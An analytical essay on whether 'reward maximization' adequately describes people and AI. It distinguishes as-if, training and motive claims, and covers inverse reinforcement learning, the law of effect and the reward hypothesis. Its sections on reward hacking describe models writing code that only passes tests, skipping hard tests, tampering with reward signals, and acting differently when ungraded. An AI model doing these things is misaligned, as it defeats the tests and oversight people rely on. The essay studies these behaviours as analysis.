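# Is Reward Maximization an Adequate Description of Human and AI Decision-Making?

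## Three claims about reward and behaviour

Reward maximization describes an agent as acting to collect as much reward as possible over time. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical feedback. Economists use a similar idea, in which people maximize utility, and neuroscientists use reinforcement learning algorithms to model how brains learn. People now also commonly describe large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in terms of reward maximization, because developers train them partly by reinforcement learning.

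People who describe an agent as a reward maximizer can mean three different things. Some mean only that an observer can model its behaviour as maximizing something. Others mean that reward shaped the agent while it was learning, or that the agent is trying to get reward. One of these claims can be true of an agent while another is false, so whether the description is adequate depends on which claim is meant.

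### Reinforcement learning in outline

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) describes an agent and an environment that act on each other in a loop. The agent takes an action based on its state, which is its situation as far as the agent can detect it. The environment then returns a new state and a reward, which is a single number. The agent's policy is the rule that maps each state to an action. In current AI systems, the policy is usually a neural network, and learning means adjusting the network's weights, which are its internal numbers, based on the rewards.

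Suppose a trainer wants an agent to eat pizza (an example adapted from the AI researcher Alex Turner). Whenever the agent eats pizza, the trainer presses a button that sends it a reward of 1. The rest of the time, the reward is 0. The state includes the positions of the agent and the pizza, and the actions are steps, reaches and bites. For a language model, the state is the text so far, the action is the text it writes next, and the reward comes from a grader, which may be a person, another model or a program that runs tests.

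An agent that took account only of the next reward would have no reason to cross a room to reach a pizza. Reinforcement learning therefore works with the return, the sum of rewards from now on, usually with later rewards counted for less:

G_t = r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + γ²·r_{t+2} + …

Here r_t is the reward at step t, and the discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. In Murphy's example γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 counts for 0.99¹⁵, or about 0.86, if it arrives after 15 steps, and about 0.84 if it arrives after 17. The quicker route to the pizza therefore has a slightly higher return. With γ at 0, only the immediate reward counts. The best policy is the one with the highest expected return.

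Murphy, like other textbook writers, says that the agent's goal is to maximize expected reward. This is an acceptable definition of the problem a learning algorithm has to solve, but it does not establish what goals the trained network has, just as a school's aims do not establish what its pupils want.

Agents also differ in how they get from a state to an action. A model-free agent relies on what it has stored from experience, either tendencies to act or estimates of the return each action tends to bring. A model-based agent predicts what each action would lead to and picks the one with the best predicted result. Say the pizza has always been behind the left-hand door, and the agent now watches the trainer carry it to the room on the right. A purely model-free agent keeps going left until enough wasted trips have changed its stored tendencies, whereas a model-based agent can go to the right-hand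 room the first time. Many systems mix the two. The difference matters for questions about motives, because an agent that plans by predicting reward must represent reward internally, while an agent that has only stored tendencies to act need not.

### What reward is not

The everyday association of reward with pleasure is misleading. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes experiments on rats that had lost 98 to 99 percent of the dopamine in two brain regions central to motivation. Popular accounts equate dopamine with pleasure. The rats never voluntarily ate, drank or pursued any other reward, yet they made the normal facial expressions of enjoyment when experimenters infused a sweet solution into their mouths. Robinson and Berridge conclude that dopamine drives "wanting" but not "liking". Dopamine also differs from reward in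 the technical sense. According to a leading hypothesis, bursts of dopamine signal prediction errors, roughly the gap between how well things turned out and how well the brain expected them to.

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that the agent chooses the option with the highest number, or the highest expected number. An observer can infer this function from the agent's preferences without the agent ever receiving it. Reward, however, is a signal the agent must receive at some moment and from some source. Parents may care a great deal about their children's welfare after their own deaths, though they will receive no signal from those years.

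Money and points are typical rewards in experimental tasks, according to the psychiatric review *Childhood maltreatment, latent vulnerability and the shift to preventative psychiatry*. But a participant who turns down money to punish a cheat, for example, may still be maximizing some utility function.

Behaviourist psychologists such as B. F. Skinner defined reinforcement by its effect, as a consequence that makes the preceding behaviour more frequent. If food does not make a rat press a lever more often, then food is not reinforcing that rat's lever-pressing. This definition does not depend on what the rat wants. In machine learning, by contrast, reward is an input to an algorithm and can be positive, negative or zero.

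### A choice between pizza and the button

Pizza and the button press have always come together. Suppose the trainer now makes the agent, which understands the set-up, choose between pizza without the button press and the button press without pizza.

The *as-if claim* is that an observer can model an agent's behaviour as maximizing some reward or utility, whatever happens inside the agent. It rests on a theorem that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out. For a finite set of options, some utility function represents the agent's preferences if and only if those preferences are complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if the agent can compare any two options. They are transitive if, whenever the agent ranks B at least as high as A and C at least as high as B, it also ranks C at least as high as A.

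Any single choice between two options can be modelled as utility maximization. If the agent chooses pizza over pressing the button, we can assign pizza a utility of 1 and the press a utility of 0. If it presses the button, we can swap the numbers. The as-if claim is therefore compatible with either choice, and neither is meaningful evidence for it. The claim becomes testable only when someone specifies the utility function beforehand. For example, if the claim is that the agent behaves as if it maximized button presses, choosing pizza would count against it.

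The *training claim* is that reward determines which behaviours grow stronger during learning. It is plainly true in the example, since the presses trained the agent to eat pizza reliably. But presses and pizza always came together in training, so that history fits an agent that pursues presses as well as it fits one that pursues pizza, and the training claim alone doesn't settle which the agent will choose. It does predict what happens after the choice. If learning is still running and the agent takes the press, its tendency to take the press grows stronger. If it takes the pizza without the press, that choice brings no reward, and over many rounds most algorithms would shift the agent towards the press, provided it sometimes tries the press. With learning switched off, neither change occurs.

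The *motive claim* is that the agent represents reward and chooses its actions in order to get it. If this is true, the agent will choose the button press over the pizza. It should still choose the reward with different food, in a different room, and with a lever instead of a button. An agent that knowingly and repeatedly picks the unrewarded pizza is evidence against the motive claim, but not against the training claim.

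The inference is weaker in the other direction, because an agent might take the press out of habit or as a means to something else. For example, an agent that valued only pizza could accept the press today if it expected the trainer to retrain it after a run of unrewarded choices. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, defines reward-seeking broadly enough to cover both a system that values a grader's approval for its own sake and one that pursues approval to protect another objective. This broad definition suits measurement, since the two can act alike. The strongest version of the motive claim, that reward is the agent's final goal, needs further evidence.

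Ordinary training cannot distinguish an agent that seeks pizza from one that seeks the trainer's press, because both do the same things as long as the trainer presses for pizza. Højmark and colleagues make the same point about language models, where a model that shares its developers' aims and one that works for the grader can behave identically while a grader is watching. An informative test has to put the two aims in conflict.

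*Coherence* is a separate question. An agent's choices are coherent if they fit one stable ranking across wordings, contexts and times. An agent that always takes the pizza is coherent, even though it is not pursuing reward. An agent that takes whichever option the trainer mentions first has no stable ranking of the two options, but reward may have shaped it just as much.

A well-known argument holds that an agent with incoherent preferences can be led to lose money. Suppose the agent prefers the press to pizza, soup to the press, and pizza to soup. Starting with pizza, it will trade the pizza for the press and the press for soup, then pay a little to trade the soup for pizza. It now has the pizza it started with but less money, and the cycle can repeat. Philosophers call this a money pump, and defenders of the argument take it to show that rational preferences are transitive. Experiments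 must determine whether people or AI systems have transitive preferences. If they do, the as-if claim becomes informative about them, because one ranking then predicts many choices. Even so, it would not follow that reward is at the top of that ranking.

### Two behaviours called reward hacking

People often cite "reward hacking" as evidence that AI systems seek reward, but the phrase covers two quite different behaviours. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early research agenda on accidents in AI, includes examples of both. In one, a cleaning robot that earns reward for not seeing any messes closes its eyes. In another, an agent playing a board game tampers with the sensor that counts the score, a failure usually called wireheading.

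Specification gaming means scoring well by a route that the designers did not intend. Suppose the trainer wants the agent to finish its pizza but presses the button at the first bite of each slice, and the agent ends up taking one bite from every slice in the box. Language models do something similar when a user asks for a working function and they write code that only returns the answers expected by the tests. The training claim explains that this behaviour grew stronger because it earned reward, but leaves the motive open. The one-bite agent may not be motivated by the button, and might ignore a press that came without pizza.

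The second behaviour is acting on the reward signal for its own sake. The agent takes control of the reward button, or does something else, because it expects this to increase the reward. Only this behaviour bears directly on the motive claim.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines reward hacking without mentioning motives. It compares a proxy reward function, which the system optimizes, with the true one, which captures what the designers want. The proxy is unhackable if raising the expected proxy return can never lower the expected true return. Over the set of all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random), two reward functions can meet this condition only if one of them is constant, giving the same reward whatever happens. So almost any imperfect reward leaves room for hacking in principle, and the proof holds even for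 a system with no motives.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) comes closer to the distinction by separating reward gaming, which exploits a mistake in the reward function, from reward tampering, which interferes with the process that computes the reward. An agent might tamper with the human feedback, the code or the memory register that stores the reward. But tampering is still a kind of act, while the motive claim is about why an agent acts. An agent could tamper out of a habit that training strengthened, and an agent seeking reward could earn it by doing its task well. Højmark and colleagues accordingly hold that reward hacking and reward-seeking do not imply each other. Their example is a model that habitually marks difficult software tests to be skipped, without ever reasoning about what the grader rewards.

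### Who relies on the description

Many economists need only the as-if claim. On the "revealed preference" view popular among them, preferences merely represent what people choose or would choose. Completeness then follows automatically, because a person who faces two options must end up with one of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists instead treat a preference as a judgment that explains the choice. The dispute matters most when somebody wants to infer what would be good for people from their choices, because a function that fits the choices isn't enough to support that inference.

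Neuroscientists rely on the training claim when they use reinforcement-learning algorithms to model how animals learn. What an animal pursues is a separate question that matters for medicine. Robinson and Berridge argue that vulnerable drug users come to want a drug more while liking it the same or even less. If users were simply maximizing pleasure, their pursuit of the drug should track how much they enjoy it.

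In reinforcement learning, the ambitious form of the reward-maximization description is the reward hypothesis, the conjecture that everything we mean by goals amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a reward signal. If it is false, there are tasks that no reward function can express.

Some arguments about the risks of AI depend on the motive claim. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of idealized reinforcement learners, argues that a sufficiently intelligent reinforcement learner will be motivated to take control of its own reward signal, since that is "almost by definition" the rational way to maximize reward. In the demonstration, an agent moves about a grid where one tile lets it alter its own sensors so that every later reward reads as roughly 10¹⁶. The argument holds for an agent that plans explicitly for the highest reward, but it holds for a network shaped by training only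 if the network has come to pursue reward.

Whether a model has learned to pursue reward affects both how far its test results can be trusted and which remedies would work. Højmark and colleagues warn that a model that works for the grader's judgment may score highly on tests of good behaviour and then behave differently where nobody is grading. Its test results would then be weak evidence of its conduct elsewhere. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) treats wireheading as a special case of reward hacking that needs its own remedy. Better-specified rewards address the loopholes that models exploit now, but an agent that would seize its reward signal needs a design that prevents it from controlling that signal.

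## Why any behaviour can be described as maximizing some reward

An observer can describe anything an agent does as maximizing reward by assigning a higher reward to whatever the agent chose than to the alternatives. Critics of this description conclude that a reward attributed after the fact explains nothing. They are right when the observer infers the reward from the behaviour and can give it any form. The description has content only when something limits the choice of reward.

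### A reward for spinning in circles

Imagine an agent that stands next to a pizza and turns left, a quarter turn at a time, forever. It never eats or explores. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, mention a construction that makes even this agent a perfect reward maximizer. Define the reward for taking action a in state s as

r(s, a) = +1 if a = π(s), and −1 otherwise,

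where π(s) is the action that the agent's policy picks in state s. The spinning agent then earns 1 for every left turn. With a discount factor of 0.99, its return is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …, which comes to 100. If it stepped towards the pizza once and then went back to turning, its return would be −1 + 0.99 × 100, or 98. Any other departure would also cost it something, so spinning is optimal.

The construction requires a deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, but this excludes very little. If the agent's behaviour depends on its past, the observer can include that past in the state. If the agent acts at random, a reward that is the same for every action makes all policies optimal, including random ones. Similarly, any history of behaviour fits a utility function that ranks that history above all others, as AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior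 of advanced AI?* points out.

This weakens the money pump argument. An agent that pays to trade in a circle looks irrational if it cares only about what it ends up with, but it may also enjoy the trading. Katja Grace of AI Impacts gives the example of an airline, which could boast of having money-pumped its round-trip passengers without worrying them. For all its behaviour shows, even an agent that only twitches might care about "whole delicate histories". A cycle of trades is therefore evidence against maximization only if we have already restricted what the agent can care about.

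The reward for spinning is just the policy in another notation. To fill in the reward for a state we haven't observed, we must already know what the agent does there. If someone moves the pizza or opens a door, we can't use this reward to predict what the agent will do. We can only fit it perfectly to the agent's actions afterward. By contrast, a reward of 1 for eating pizza is far shorter than the list of moves it predicts, and it applies to rooms the agent has never seen.

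Defenders can reply that real agents are unlikely to have such strange rewards. Training that scores outcomes tends to weaken a habit of running in circles, so an agent trained this way probably behaves as if outcomes matter. This argument is reasonable, but it relies on facts about the training, and the existence of a reward that fits the behaviour doesn't strengthen it.

### Many rewards fit the same policy

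Engineers often want to infer a reward from behaviour. For example, they may want a car to drive the way a person does when that person can't spell out what good driving involves. Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to do this. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which rewards make a given policy optimal. A reward qualifies if, in every state, following the policy brings at least as high an expected return as taking some other action first and following the policy afterwards. If rewards attach to states, the condition is

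(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

Here R lists the reward for each state, and P_π and P_a are tables of the probabilities of moving between states under the policy and under action a. The term (I − γP_π)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix, gives the expected return from each state under the policy. If R is zero everywhere, the left side is zero and the condition holds for any policy, so any behaviour is consistent with an agent that is indifferent to everything.

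Ng and Russell dealt with this by favouring rewards under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. This produces a usable answer, but the preference for wide margins is their own assumption, and the observed behaviour is not evidence that it is correct.

Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same choices as rewards of 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1, which are the same rewards shifted and rescaled. No experiment can rule out a constant reward either. The ambiguity is more serious when two substantively different rewards both make the policy optimal in the environment where we observe it. For example, a reward for pizza and a reward for the press both fit the behaviour as long as pizza and the press always come together.

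Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who fully controls how actions lead from one state to another can eliminate this last kind of ambiguity with a few experiments. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, reach a similar result for agents that choose somewhat randomly but favour better actions. Observing such an agent in sufficiently different environments reveals its reward up to a constant.

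These results depend on restrictions that the spinning example lacks. Amin and Singh attach rewards to states, so an agent can't earn reward for the act of turning left, and they hold the reward fixed while the environment changes. They also assume that the agent behaves optimally everywhere. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) think such assumptions are unlikely to hold for agents built from language models. These assumptions do not hold for people, who make mistakes.

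### Telling preferences from mistakes

When someone loses a game of chess, their moves fit two explanations equally well: they wanted to win and played badly, or they wanted to lose and chose their moves well. We normally infer the first. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this problem is general. They describe an agent as a reward paired with a "planner" that turns the reward into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's skill and biases.

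They then assume that the observer knows the agent's entire policy, so that no further observation could help. Even so, for any reward whatsoever, some planner turns it into exactly that policy. Three degenerate pairs always fit:

- a reward of zero, with a planner that produces this policy whatever the reward;
- a reward of 1 for doing whatever the agent does, with a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward;
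- the negative of that reward, with a planner that takes the action with the lowest.

The observer can also take any sensible account, reverse both the agent's preferences and the quality of its planning, and still explain the same behaviour. For example, an agent that loves pizza and plans well behaves just like one that hates pizza and plans as badly as possible.

Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't identify the right pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the pair. A program for any fitting pair can also compute the policy, by applying the planner to the reward. A few more lines turn the policy into any of the three degenerate pairs, so those pairs are always close to the simplest possible. Reversing a reward and its planner also takes only a few lines, so simplicity doesn't distinguish the pizza lover from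 the pizza hater.

The claim that sensible accounts are more complex than degenerate ones is only a conjecture. The argument for it is that a sensible account must include a lot of detail about human error, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Simplicity also depends on the programming language used to measure it, and someone could design a language specifically to make the sensible account the shortest.

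This result is fairly harmless to the as-if claim, since all of these pairs predict the same behaviour. It is a much bigger problem for anyone who wants to infer an agent's goals, or what would be good for it, from behaviour alone. A machine that served the wrong reward could serve the person it was meant to help badly. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the observer can't rule out a shortfall at least half as large as the worst possible one.

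People nonetheless agree fairly often about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what counts as roughly rational, and that they could not have learned these assumptions from behaviour alone. Their theorem applies to an observer who sees only behaviour. Evidence from inside a brain or a neural network might narrow the options, but someone would still have to interpret it.

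### The circularity of the law of effect

Psychologists had a version of this dispute decades earlier. Edward Thorndike's law of effect holds that animals come to repeat responses that lead to a satisfying state of affairs. Postman (1947), in *The History and Present Status of the Law of Effect*, warned that if we can identify a satisfying state only by watching what the animal learns, a critic could reduce the law to "The animal does what it does because it does it." Skinner defined reinforcement by its effect on behaviour, which seems to invite the same objection. We say that a rat pressed a lever more because food reinforced the pressing, and that food is a reinforcer because the rat pressed more.

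Paul Meehl's *On the Circularity of the Law of Effect* (1950) proposed a way to avoid this circularity. Meehl imagines a Martian scientist with no notion of pleasure, watching a rat in a T-shaped maze. At first the rat turns left and right about equally often, but it gradually comes to turn right nearly every time. A right turn brings it closer to a green wall, the North Pole and a dynamo across campus, and also leads it to a cup of sunflower seeds. By varying these one at a time, the Martian finds that only the seeds affect which way the rat turns, and mostly when it has not eaten recently.

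So far the Martian knows only that seeds strengthen right turns in this maze. The important next step is to test whether they also strengthen other behaviour, such as pulling chains, pressing levers and rolling marbles. Under Meehl's "weak law of effect", anything that reinforces one response will reinforce every other response the animal can learn. A stimulus that strengthened one learnable response but not another would disprove this law. The "strong law" adds that all such learning requires a reinforcer of this kind, which a clear case of learning without one would disprove.

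Meehl allows exceptions. For example, it would be nearly impossible to teach a very hungry cat to carry fresh liver across a room and put it in a box, because the cat would eat the liver. He accepts such exceptions if the experimenter can identify the competing response independently. If any failure could count as an exception, the law would be empty again.

In 1959, David Premack published a principle for predicting reinforcers before any training. Under this principle, an activity that an animal does more of when free to choose will reinforce one that it does less of. The experimenter measures how much time the animal spends on each activity, then makes access to one depend on doing the other. In a 1962 experiment, Premack found that thirsty rats would run in order to drink, and that rats with plenty of water but little access to a running wheel would drink in order to run. If the principle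 is right, an activity that an animal does moderately often will reinforce the activities it does less, but not those it does more. That would count against Meehl's weak law, so the law is not true merely by definition.

William Timberlake and James Allison argued in 1974 that what matters is whether the arrangement deprives the animal of an activity. Say a rat left to itself drinks for 20 minutes and runs for 5. The experimenter then demands 8 minutes of drinking for each minute of running. If the rat kept drinking for 20 minutes, it would get only 2.5 minutes of running, half its usual amount. Timberlake and Allison predict that it will drink more, whereas Premack's principle predicts no such increase, because running is the less popular activity. In general, they expect reinforcement when

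I / C > O_i / O_c,

where I is the amount of the required activity that earns an amount C of the other, and O_i and O_c are the amounts of each that the animal does when free. In the example, 8/1 is greater than 20/5. Had the experimenter asked for only 2 minutes of drinking per minute of running, the theory would predict no increase. Allison and Timberlake tested the idea with rats drinking saccharin solutions, and found that access to a less preferred solution could reinforce drinking of a preferred one.

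Experiments can show that these theories are wrong because the experimenter measures everything in them separately. Noam Chomsky's 1959 review of Skinner's book *Verbal Behavior* objected that Skinner stopped doing this when he explained language. Skinner suggested, for example, that effects a writer's work will have only much later may reinforce the writer, and that people talk to themselves because doing so is reinforcing. Chomsky objected that such a reinforcer need not reach the person or even exist, as long as the person hopes for it. "Reinforced by" then means little more than "likes" or "wants", and sounds scientific because the term comes from experiments with levers and food pellets. The objection doesn't apply to those experiments, but it does apply to anyone who explains a poem or a friendship by a reward they can't otherwise identify.

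### Self-interest by definition

Psychological egoism is the view that everyone always acts out of self-interest. If someone gives anonymously to charity, an egoist may say that the donor must have wanted to give, and so was satisfying their own desire. Joel Feinberg replied in the 1958 essay *Psychological Egoism* that this confuses whose motive it is with what the motive aims at. A donor acts on their own motives, but those motives may still aim at someone else's good.

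Feinberg also asked what egoists would count as an unselfish act. If nothing could count, their claim that all acts are selfish tells us nothing about people, and we would need new words for the difference between a donor and a thief. The same goes for the claim that everyone maximizes their own reward, if "reward" covers whatever a person turns out to pursue. An egoist who says that people help only to end their own distress has made a real claim, because we can check whether they still help when they could easily walk away. (Joseph Butler's older argument addresses egoists who make real claims of this kind.)

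### What the as-if defence forbids

Paul Samuelson proposed the revealed preference approach in economics in 1938. Its central rule, the weak axiom, is that a person who buys one bundle of goods when they could have afforded another never buys the second when they can afford the first.

Suppose pizza costs $2 and soup costs $1, and a shopper spends $10 on four pizzas and two soups. Two pizzas and four soups would have cost only $8. The next week the prices swap, and the shopper spends $10 on two pizzas and four soups, although the first bundle would now cost $8. These choices violate the weak axiom. If more food is always better, no fixed utility function over the two goods fits both purchases.

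Revealed preference therefore rules out some patterns of choice, and experimenters can check whether people show them. But it rules them out only if the economist holds the goods and the tastes fixed. If pizza this week and pizza next week count as different goods, or if tastes may change at any time, the same choices no longer violate the axiom. The axiom also doesn't restrict what people want, so a shopper who spent everything on soup every week would satisfy it. Armstrong and Mindermann think revealed preference is often an acceptable approximation, but they object to inferring that someone who failed at something achievable wanted to fail.

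Milton Friedman's 1953 essay *The Methodology of Positive Economics* defended theories whose assumptions are literally false. An expert billiard player makes shots as if working out the equations of motion, and leaves grow on a tree as if each were seeking the most sunlight, though neither the player nor the leaves calculate anything. Friedman argued that we should judge such theories by how well they predict. His examples pass that test because he states in advance what is being maximized. If leaves grew thickest on the shaded side of the tree, the sunlight theory would be wrong. His argument therefore doesn't support deciding what is maximized after seeing where the leaves grew.

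Friedman's argument doesn't support the motive claim either, since it also applies to leaves, which have no motives. And a theory that ignores the mechanism may fail in new conditions. On a level billiard table, the as-if theory predicts a player's shots equally well whether the player calculates them or relies on practised habits. On a slightly tilted table, a player who calculated would adjust immediately, but one who relied on habit would miss for a while, so the theory would predict that player less well.

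The philosopher Daniel Dennett went further and argued for what he called the intentional stance, in which we can properly attribute beliefs and desires to a system when doing so helps us predict it. For example, it is easier to predict a chess computer by asking what a good player would do than by tracing its circuits. Dennett also considered a lectern, which we could describe as wanting to stay where it is. This predicts the lectern's behaviour perfectly, but we already knew that it would stay put, so we gain nothing by attributing the desire. The spinning agent's supposed desire to turn left fails for the same reason. But if we attribute a desire for pizza to an agent, we predict that it will take a new route when the old one is blocked, and this can turn out to be false.

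### Making the claim testable

Besides naming the reward beforehand, defenders of the reward-maximization description need to limit the form it can take and use it to predict behaviour in new cases. If the reward is the amount of pizza eaten, they can't also reward a left turn or an entire history just because it occurred. If the pizza is moved to another room, the agent should go there. An agent that returns to the empty spot instead is evidence against the claim, and a defender who blames a planning error should be able to say in advance when such errors will happen.

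Even the standard form of reward, a sum of separate amounts for each step, is a restriction. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh prove that the usual axioms of rational choice do not guarantee this form. It requires an additional assumption, roughly that the value of what comes next does not depend on what came before.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a number. They ask how much better we can predict an agent by assuming that it pursues a given utility function than by guessing at random. Since an agent may pursue a goal clumsily, they consider a whole range of competence. In the simplest case, with a single decision, they predict that the agent will choose each action with probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility). At β = 0 the prediction is random, and as β grows it approaches perfect play. They use whichever β predicts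 best. For a single decision, the score is

max over β of E[log π_β(action)] − log(1/n),

where π_β is the predicted probability, n is the number of available actions, and E is the average over what the agent really does.

In their example, a mouse has cheese on its left or right, and the utility is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 percent of the time, the best prediction of its moves has an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness towards cheese. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions, and one that moves at random scores 0.

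The trivial reward reappears here because, as MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score if the utility function can depend on the agent's own actions. They avoid this by using utility functions that depend on other variables, such as where the agent ends up. Suppose the spinning agent is facing the pizza and can turn left, turn right, stand still or step forward to eat. Its left turn gets the maximum score, log 4 or 1.39, if utility can depend on its actions. The score is only log(4/3), or 0.29, if utility can depend only on whether it eats the pizza, since two other actions would also have left the pizza uneaten.

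The remaining 0.29 is for avoiding pizza. The measure scores doing as badly as possible the same as doing as well as possible, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues mention that a minus sign could mark such cases. The sign would show that the mouse avoids cheese, but not whether it dislikes cheese or is very bad at getting it.

The measure also accounts for how easy a goal is to reach. In a small grid with a cliff, MacDermott and colleagues widened the target area and found that the best policies scored lower for reaching it. When many policies would succeed, success is weaker evidence of a goal. But the score depends heavily on which variables the researcher chooses, and it can be misleadingly low if the agent cares about something nobody measured. Calculating it may also be impractical for large systems.

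Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure can be objective. They ask whether a mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. They also describe a mouse that will fall into a black hole whichever way it moves, so that pursuing the black hole looks the same as wandering. The black hole is less of a problem if the score measures evidence for a goal, as MacDermott and colleagues intend, because a situation in which every action has the same result provides no evidence. The question about cheese is harder because offering the mouse other foods would rule out some answers but always leave finer distinctions untested. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. That is enough for the as-if claim, provided that the model could have fitted badly.

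Arghal and colleagues ran a test that a reward description could fail. They told GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, to reach a goal square in a grid, and compared its moves with the best possible ones. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference to its performance, as expected if it was heading for the goal. But when they added a key that opened nothing, the model picked it up in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. A reward reconstructed afterwards could fit these moves better by including a small bonus for keys. Because the researchers had specified the goal in advance, the detours counted as prediction errors.

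## Which goals a reward function can express

An observer who is free to choose any reward can find one that fits any behaviour, even spinning in circles. But if the reward must take a standard form, such as an amount for each step that depends only on what happens in that step, some goals may be impossible to express.

### Two hypotheses about reward

In 2004, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, proposed that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" is "well thought of" as maximizing the expected total of "a received scalar signal", a single number called the reward. This reward hypothesis is about what rewards can express, so it could be true even if no animal or machine were trying to get reward.

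*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which Sutton co-wrote, proposes a separate conjecture, that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as "subserving the maximisation of ..." by an agent in its environment. For example, a squirrel whose only goal is to minimize hunger still has to recognize good nuts, remember where it hid them and bluff other squirrels that might steal them. Silver and colleagues accept that rewarding an ability directly could produce almost any ability, for example by giving an agent a reward for each grammatical sentence. They conjecture that abilities like language would also arise in the service of simpler rewards.

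Either hypothesis could be true without the other. Even if reward functions cannot express some goals, pursuing food may be enough to make a squirrel clever. In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues replied to Silver and colleagues that a single-number reward can encourage unsafe behaviour where safety is critical.

### From preferences to utilities

Whether rewards can express every goal depends on how we define a goal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) treats a goal as a set of preferences over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions. The preferences also cover lotteries, which produce one history or another with known probabilities.

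They start from four axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. In the axioms, A ≽ B means A is at least as good as B, A ~ B means A and B are equally good, and pA + (1 − p)C is a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise.

- Completeness: A ≽ B or B ≽ A. The agent can compare any two options.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- Independence: A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C, for any p above 0 and below 1. An agent that prefers pizza to soup also prefers a coin toss between pizza and salad to a coin toss between soup and salad.
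- Continuity: if A ≽ B ≽ C, then pA + (1 − p)C ~ B for some p from 0 to 1. Some gamble between the best and the worst option is exactly as good as the middle one.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function u represents them, so that A ≽ B exactly when u(A) ≥ u(B), and

u(pA + (1 − p)B) = p·u(A) + (1 − p)·u(B).

The proof constructs the utilities from the agent's preferences. Say pizza has a utility of 1 and going hungry has a utility of 0. If the agent finds soup exactly as good as a 70 percent chance of pizza and a 30 percent chance of going hungry, soup has a utility of 0.7. We can then use these utilities to predict other choices. A coin toss between pizza and soup has a utility of 0.85, so the agent should prefer it to an 80 percent chance of pizza. An agent that chose otherwise would violate the axioms. The utilities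 are unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

### From utilities to a sum of rewards

The theorem assigns a utility to each whole history but doesn't divide it among the steps. One way to divide it is to set the reward for step t after history h to the change in utility, u(h·t) − u(h), where h·t means h followed by t. These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. As Bowling and colleagues point out, this makes the reward hypothesis trivially true of any preferences that satisfy the four axioms. But the reward for a step, such as eating a bite of pizza, may then depend on everything the agent has done before.

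A reward that depends only on the latest step is called a Markov reward. To guarantee one, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. For every step t there must be a discount γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for any two continuations A and B,

[1/(1 + γ(t))]·(t·A) + [γ(t)/(1 + γ(t))]·B ~ [1/(1 + γ(t))]·(t·B) + [γ(t)/(1 + γ(t))]·A.

Suppose t is an hour's wait, A is pizza, B is soup and γ(t) is 1. The first side is then a coin toss between pizza after an hour and soup now, and the second is a coin toss between soup after an hour and pizza now. The agent must be indifferent between the two tosses, because the wait lowers the value of either meal by the same amount. If γ(t) is 0.5, the wait halves the difference in value between pizza and soup, and each delayed meal gets a probability of two thirds to compensate. In general, a step may shrink the difference in value between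 two continuations but never reverse it.

Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if some Markov reward r gives

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(h).

If the discount is the same at every step, this is the ordinary discounted return. The reward hypothesis, as they interpret it, is therefore true of exactly the goals that satisfy the five axioms.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh replace the fifth axiom with a weaker one, memorylessness, under which past events never change how the agent ranks future ones. The result is u(t·h) = r(t) + m(t)·u(h), where m(t) is a reward multiplier that can be any positive number. Suppose finding a bottle of hot sauce doubles the value of every later meal. The agent still ranks its later meals in the same order, so its preferences are memoryless. But no fixed reward for finding the sauce is right, because the sauce adds more value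 before a feast than before a snack. Also requiring additivity sets every multiplier to 1, which makes utility a plain sum of rewards.

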